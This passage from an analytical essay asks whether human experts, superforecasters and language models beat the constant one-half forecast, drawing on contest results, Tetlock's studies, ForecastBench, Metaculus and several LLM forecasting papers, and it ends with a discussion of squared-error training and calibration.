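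The organisers used a logarithmic score, in which lower is better. Answering one half throughout scored 40.21, and the best entrant scored 25.68. To score 25.68 with the same confidence every time, a person would have to assign a probability of about 64 percent to every event that happened and 36 percent to every event that didn't.

The contest results may overstate entrants' skill for two reasons. Anyone who skipped a question received the answer of the blog's author, Scott Alexander, who had entered first. He finished at the 54th percentile, well ahead of the constant one-half answer, so skipping could help a weak entrant, although most people didn't skip questions. Luck also helped the winner, Ryan Kupyn. He thought others were underrating the chance of a Russian invasion, and he chose his answers about inflation and asset prices to match. He believes he would have done much worse than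 the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

The next contest had about 3,300 entrants and 50 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that answering 50 percent to everything would have been very slightly better than getting the mean score on each question. The contest used Metaculus's version of the logarithmic score, so a few people who were confidently wrong could pull the mean far below a typical entrant's score. The comparison with the mean therefore doesn't show that half the entrants did worse than one half, and the blog doesn't give a percentile for the constant answer that year.

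Some entrants were clearly more skilled than others. Five of the 15 best forecasters from 2022 took part again and on average reached the 88th percentile. The median superforecaster beat 84 percent of the other participants in the first contest and about 70 percent in the second. The average of all entrants' reports reached the 84th percentile in the first contest and the 95th in the second, as one would expect from the formula for averaged reports.

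### Tetlock's political experts

The claim that experts can't beat guessing usually goes back to *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He collected forecasts from economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts in a project that took almost 20 years. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts.

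Tetlock's uninformed baseline gave each answer a probability of one third rather than one half, because his basic method was to offer three possible answers, as Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. A question might ask whether economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or higher.

It is misleading to call this baseline a dart-throwing chimpanzee, as people often do. If each dart picked one of three answers as certain, the chimpanzee would score 0 a third of the time and 2 otherwise on Brier's original scale. It would average 1.33, twice the 0.67 for equal probabilities. An expert who only just matches equal probabilities therefore scores much better than someone who picks answers at random.

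*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert was slightly more accurate than guessing but slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for people without expertise, were far less accurate than the experts. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later objected, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and that the study had not shown that they were no better than chimpanzees.

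The experts included in the average also differed greatly in style. Tetlock called those who relied on one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many sources "foxes". The hedgehogs were much more likely to call something certain or impossible, and they scored clearly worse than equal probabilities. The foxes narrowly beat equal probabilities, and sometimes the simple rule too.

As a group, the hedgehogs may have known as much as the foxes. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95 percent of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70 percent of individual foxes. The hedgehogs' mistakes were extreme but went in different directions, so averaging removed more of them. Their forecasts, like those of full Bayes in Lehner's simulation, seem to have contained useful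 information but been overconfident.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), objected that Tetlock had deliberately asked hard and controversial questions. Tetlock left out questions that experts would consider dumb, and Caplan thinks experts agree on those and are usually right. Collins adds that the fixed answer options helped the uninformed procedure by preventing it from assigning probability to absurd possibilities such as growth of a million percent.

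Both points help explain why experts had only a small lead over equal probabilities, but not why they lost to the simple rule, which faced the same questions and answers. A better explanation is that the experts had little reason to try hard. They were anonymous, no winners were made public, and many probably answered without much thought.

### Skilled forecasters

A US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2013, designed to bring out the best performance. Five research teams competed on more than 200 questions about world politics and economics, and the Good Judgment Project won. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best methods for combining forecasts were on the right side of one half in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. Even with the extreme overconfidence of rounding every forecast to 0 or 1, those methods would have scored 0.138, well below the 0.25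 from always answering one half. But daily forecasts include the last days of a question, when the answer may be almost obvious.

The project put the top 2 percent of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Their results did not get worse the following year, although they should have if the forecasters had only been lucky.

Superforecasters also took part in ForecastBench. In early 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.086 for them, about a third of the score for always answering one half on the same scale. A calibrated forecaster who was about 90 percent sure of every answer would get the same score. Even with the adjustment, the score depends on how predictable the benchmark's questions are as a whole.

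### Questions or people?

These studies use different scales and baselines, but skill scores measured against the uninformed answer allow a rough comparison. The Metaculus figures here come from its track record and cover the whole life of each question:

| Forecasts | Uninformed answer | Score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| M6, median team | 0.16 | 0.162 | −1% |
| M6, best team | 0.16 | 0.1565 | 2% |
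| Metaculus crowd, 64 AI questions | 0.25 | 0.210 | 16% |
| Metaculus weighted forecast, 64 AI questions | 0.25 | 0.160 | 36% |
| Metaculus crowd, 1,735 questions on all topics | 0.25 | 0.127 | 49% |
| Metaculus weighted forecast, 1,735 questions on all topics | 0.25 | 0.122 | 51% |
| Superforecasters on ForecastBench | 0.25 | 0.086 | 66% |

Differences in the questions probably explain most of the variation between the studies. The best of 163 M6 teams, competing for large prizes, had a skill of 2 percent, while an ordinary Metaculus crowd had 49 percent. The crowd is unlikely to have been that much more able. But no group of people answered all of these sets of questions, so the exact share due to the questions can't be calculated.

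Metaculus comes closest to a controlled comparison, since the platform and its methods are the same for every topic. The crowd median scored 0.083 worse on AI questions than on all questions, while the weighted forecast scored only 0.038 worse. So perhaps half of the crowd's difficulty with AI came from the questions themselves, and the rest from how the platform combined its users' reports. This estimate is rough because there were only 64 AI questions and they may have attracted different users.

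Researchers can also make a test easier or harder through their choice of questions. For their study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions that were neither hopeless nor trivial. They thought it far-fetched that anyone could name the US president 25 years in advance, but it took little insight to see that North Korea was more likely than Iceland to acquire nuclear weapons. Almost anyone could beat one half on a test with enough questions about countries like Iceland.

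Hard questions can keep everyone close to the baseline, but no one has to do worse than it, because a forecaster can always give equal probabilities. When people do worse over many questions, as 100 of the M6 teams and Tetlock's hedgehogs did, it is usually because they were more confident than their knowledge justified.

People and methods also make a large difference when the questions are the same. In the intelligence tournament, the Good Judgment Project's best methods did 60 percent better than the simple average of forecasters who worked alone and without training. Tetlock and colleagues attribute about 10 percent each to better recruitment, to training, and to teamwork or prediction markets. Better ways of combining the forecasts added a further 35 percent.

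## Have language models beaten one half?

In 2023 Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, in a three-month forecasting tournament on Metaculus. On the 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.20, while the median of the human forecasts scored 0.07 (*Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, 2023). Always answering one half would have scored 0.25. The humans clearly beat that, but GPT-4's lead over it could easily have been luck (p = 0.23).

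With only 23 questions, GPT-4 would have needed a score of about 0.17 to pass the usual significance test, so the result doesn't show that its forecasts were uninformative. It was on the right side of one half 16 times, or 70 percent of the time. A forecaster who is right that often and always gives 70 percent to the favored side scores 0.21, so GPT-4 doesn't seem to have been badly overconfident. Schoenegger and Park thought that training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, might instead have kept its reports too close to 50 percent. Its reports varied less than the crowd's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

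A larger test soon followed. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, gave 14 models 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, without any news articles. They write that most of the models scored around 0.25 or worse. These are the scores of the best model in each of five series, with a simple prompt and with one that told the model to write out its reasoning:

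| Model | Simple prompt | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 0.208 | 0.209 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.220 | 0.215 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.226 | 0.268 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.243 | 0.230 |

Llama 2 beat the constant one-half answer with the simple prompt but scored clearly worse than that baseline when it reasoned in writing. The human crowd scored 0.149 on the same questions.

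### The best systems in 2026

The leading systems now score far below 0.25. The forum post *AI forecasting in 2026* gives ForecastBench scores from October 2025 of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the gap between the best systems and the superforecasters was too small to detect. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, Cassi, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for three entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, and the institute claims only that parity is likely.

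Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones and searches for recent information on them. It then collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning before it gives a final probability.

Good Judgment, whose business is superforecasting, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in July 2024. The forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although experiments have shown that teams do better. The institute accounts for the two-year gap by statistically adjusting for how hard the questions were, and it agrees that this adjustment grows less reliable with time. Published scores also change because the benchmark rescales its results using a reference value that changes. Dominus found that this value had risen by 36.9 percent, which lowered the superforecasters' index by 4.7 points in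 four months although their difficulty-adjusted score hadn't changed.

This objection matters much more for the claim of parity than for the comparison with one half, because the best AI systems would still score far below 0.25 even if a new group of superforecasters did much better than the old one. Good Judgment's other complaint, that systems may be copying market prices, matters more here, since a system can beat one half by copying a good price, without any forecasting ability. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. But half of ForecastBench's questions are generated from databases and have no market price, and the institute reports that AI systems matched the superforecasters on those in May.

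Metaculus has a fresher human baseline. It pays professional forecasters to answer some of the same questions as the bots in its tournaments, and it hides their answers so that the bots can't copy them. In early 2026, as Metaculus reports, ten professionals and the ten best bots each formed a team, and the two teams answered 99 questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each season:

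| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The professionals won every time, but their lead in the last two seasons could easily have been luck (p = 0.935 in the summer). These scores only compare forecasters with one another, so they can't be converted into a distance from 0.25. They are also for a selected team of bots, and the combined forecast of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, so bots in general were still well behind.

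In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI has more or less won the contest over traditional questions, but he lists kinds of question on which the systems are weaker or untested, including the progress of AI itself. In the summer of 2026, he writes, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did solve one, so a report of 0.05 had a squared error of 0.90.

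### Five models on Kalshi questions

Language models still score close to 0.25 or much worse on some tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five leading models 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and the models saw only each question and its description. Since 40 percent of the answers were yes, giving that base rate as the probability for every question scored 0.241. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, and the other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433, which is worse than picking probabilities at random.

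Nel attributes these scores to overconfidence, but a misunderstanding of the prompt probably explains much of them. The prompt asked each model to answer yes or no and then give the probability of yes. GPT-5.2 answered no 231 times but gave a probability below 50 percent only once, so it seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer. A model that correctly answers no with 95 percent confidence should have a squared error of 0.0025. If it reports 95 percent and that number is scored as the probability of yes, its squared error is 0.9025.

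Other figures in Nel's paper support this reading. When GPT-5.2 stated a number above 90 percent, only about a third of the questions turned out yes, but 72 percent of its yes-or-no answers were right. Three other models also answered no far more often than they gave a low probability of yes. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, answered no 204 times but stated a number below 50 percent only 42 times. Claude's two counts were close, at 191 and 177, so it probably followed the instruction.

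Nel's tables give enough detail for a rough rescoring. The last column assumes that each model was stating confidence in its own answer:

| Model | Answers right | Average confidence | Published score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.227 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.339 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.347 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.433 | 0.25 |
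| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.346 | 0.26 |

On this estimate the models did about as well as the two uninformed baselines, some slightly better and some slightly worse. Each model was still overconfident, with average confidence higher than its share of right answers. By the midpoint rule, someone who always says 80 percent must be right more than 65 percent of the time to beat one half. GPT-5.2 was almost exactly at that point.

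Nel also concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, mainly because GPT-5.2 used by far the most reasoning and had the worst published score. The misunderstanding accounts for most of that score. A weaker version of the conclusion may still hold, because the three models that Nel describes as using extra reasoning were overconfident by 12 to 16 percentage points, compared with about 5 for Claude and 9 for DeepSeek. But the five models come from five companies and differ in many other ways, so reasoning may not explain the gap.

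### Six models on Polymarket questions

The results of Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, are easier to interpret, because they asked only for a probability. They drew 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and gave six models the question and nothing else. About half of the questions resolved on or after 30 June 2025:

| Model | Brier score | Skill against one half | Skill against the base rate |
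|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 27% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 24% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 23% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 16% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 6% | −8% |

All six beat one half, but the base-rate answer, which always gives the less common outcome a probability of about a third, scored about 0.216. That was better than Qwen 7B and not significantly worse than Qwen 32B. On questions that resolved by the end of 2024, Qwen 7B scored 0.264, clearly worse than one half.

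Some answers to the later questions may have been in the training data of three of the models. Li and colleagues treat these questions as a test of real forecasting because the answers came after the models' training, which is true for Opus 4.1, whose training data ended in March 2025. However, they list the end of the training data as July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. This possible advantage makes it more striking that the newer models scored no better than the older ones.

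### Retrieval, questions, models and confidence

The Kalshi and Polymarket tests gave the models no news, whereas Cassi's system searches for it. Halawi and colleagues tested both arrangements on the same questions. The best model on its own scored 0.208, and their full system, which retrieved and summarised news articles, scored 0.179. Retrieval can't account for all of the 0.029 improvement, because the full system also used a specially trained model and combined several forecasts. When the system found at least five relevant articles, its score improved slightly, to 0.175. But the crowd's score improved by more, from 0.149 to 0.142, so these questions were probably easier, and the articles didn't bring the system any closer to the crowd.

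The choice of questions can matter more than retrieval. On forecasts where the crowd's probability was between 30 and 70 percent, Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240. Such forecasts made up about half of the total, and on a benchmark built only from questions like these, both would have scored barely better than the constant one-half answer. In the Polymarket study, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports. Part of that difference is noise, since there were only 34 geopolitical questions and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same ones. The sports results are firmer evidence, since there were about 240 questions and all four Claude models scored between 0.195 and 0.208.

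How much a newer or larger model helps depends on the model it replaces. Moving from Qwen 7B to Qwen 32B lowered the score by 0.024 in Li and colleagues' study. Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 made no significant difference, and Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.1 by a small but significant 0.009. In its spring tournament, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with the same basic prompt and different models. GPT-5.1 came first, the newer GPT-5.2 third and the older o3 fourth, but the differences were well within the margin of error.

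Those simple bots did worse than the elaborate ones, and only one finished among the tournament's top 20 bots. The winner ran several research tools at once, including news searches and a program that read the web pages where the answers would appear, then combined multiple forecasts. Bot makers improved such systems while the underlying models were also improving, so the rise in the bot team's score from −20 to −1.25 doesn't show how much each contributed. Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

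Overconfidence explains much of the variation on the Kalshi questions. Moving each model's confidence in its own answer halfway to 50 percent would put all five estimated scores between 0.21 and 0.23. GPT-5.2's score would improve from 0.25 to 0.22 without any news, a gain about as large as the one Halawi and colleagues got from their whole system. The models thus extracted similar amounts of information from the questions and differed mainly in how confident their answers were. A fair test of this correction would need new questions, because halfway was chosen after looking at these results.

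### Training on squared error

Nel thinks that models are overconfident partly because ordinary training rewards correct predictions without penalizing misplaced confidence. This isn't quite right about the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text, because developers usually grade those predictions with the logarithmic score, which is proper. But those probabilities are about words, so a model can learn very accurately how often people write "90 percent" without learning how often the events they describe happen. Nel also suspects that human raters prefer confident answers, which would push reports away from one half. Schoenegger and Park blamed the same kind of training for pulling reports toward one half.

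A more direct approach is to have a model state probabilities for claims whose outcomes are known, and to use the squared error as the penalty. For a report r on a claim with probability p, the slope of the expected penalty is

2(r − p)

so training should push the report towards p from either side, and harder the further away it is. If a model says 0.9 about claims that are true 60 percent of the time, the average penalty is 0.33, and it falls to 0.24 when the report comes down to 0.6. Grading only the yes-or-no answer would leave the confidence where it was, because every report above one half gives the same answer. Absolute error would push the report up to 1.

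For questions that a model can't tell apart, the best report under squared error is the base rate of the training questions, which is one half only if yes and no are equally common. A model trained on questions like those in the Kalshi test would learn to fall back on 40 percent. If its developers trained it on both a positive and a negative wording of each question, it could still learn which events are rare, but it would have no reason to favor the answer "no" regardless of the event.

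When squared-error training works on an overconfident model, more of the model's answers should therefore fall near one half. But such answers can also mean that the model has missed something it could have learned. Learning to separate 60 percent chances from 40 percent ones lowers the average penalty by only 0.01, so training needs many outcomes to distinguish such a weak signal from noise.

Training that uses squared error can still encourage overconfidence. Halawi and colleagues trained their forecasting model on examples of its own reasoning that had led to better forecasts than the crowd's. Suppose the crowd correctly gives a claim a 70 percent chance. A report of 0.7 never beats the crowd, while a report of 0.9 beats it whenever the claim is true, which is 70 percent of the time. But the average penalty is higher for a report of 0.9 (0.25) than for a report of 0.7 (0.21). A model that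 learns only from the winning examples would learn to exaggerate, so this method needs some safeguard against extreme reports. Averaging the penalty over all the examples, including those that lost to the crowd, avoids the problem.
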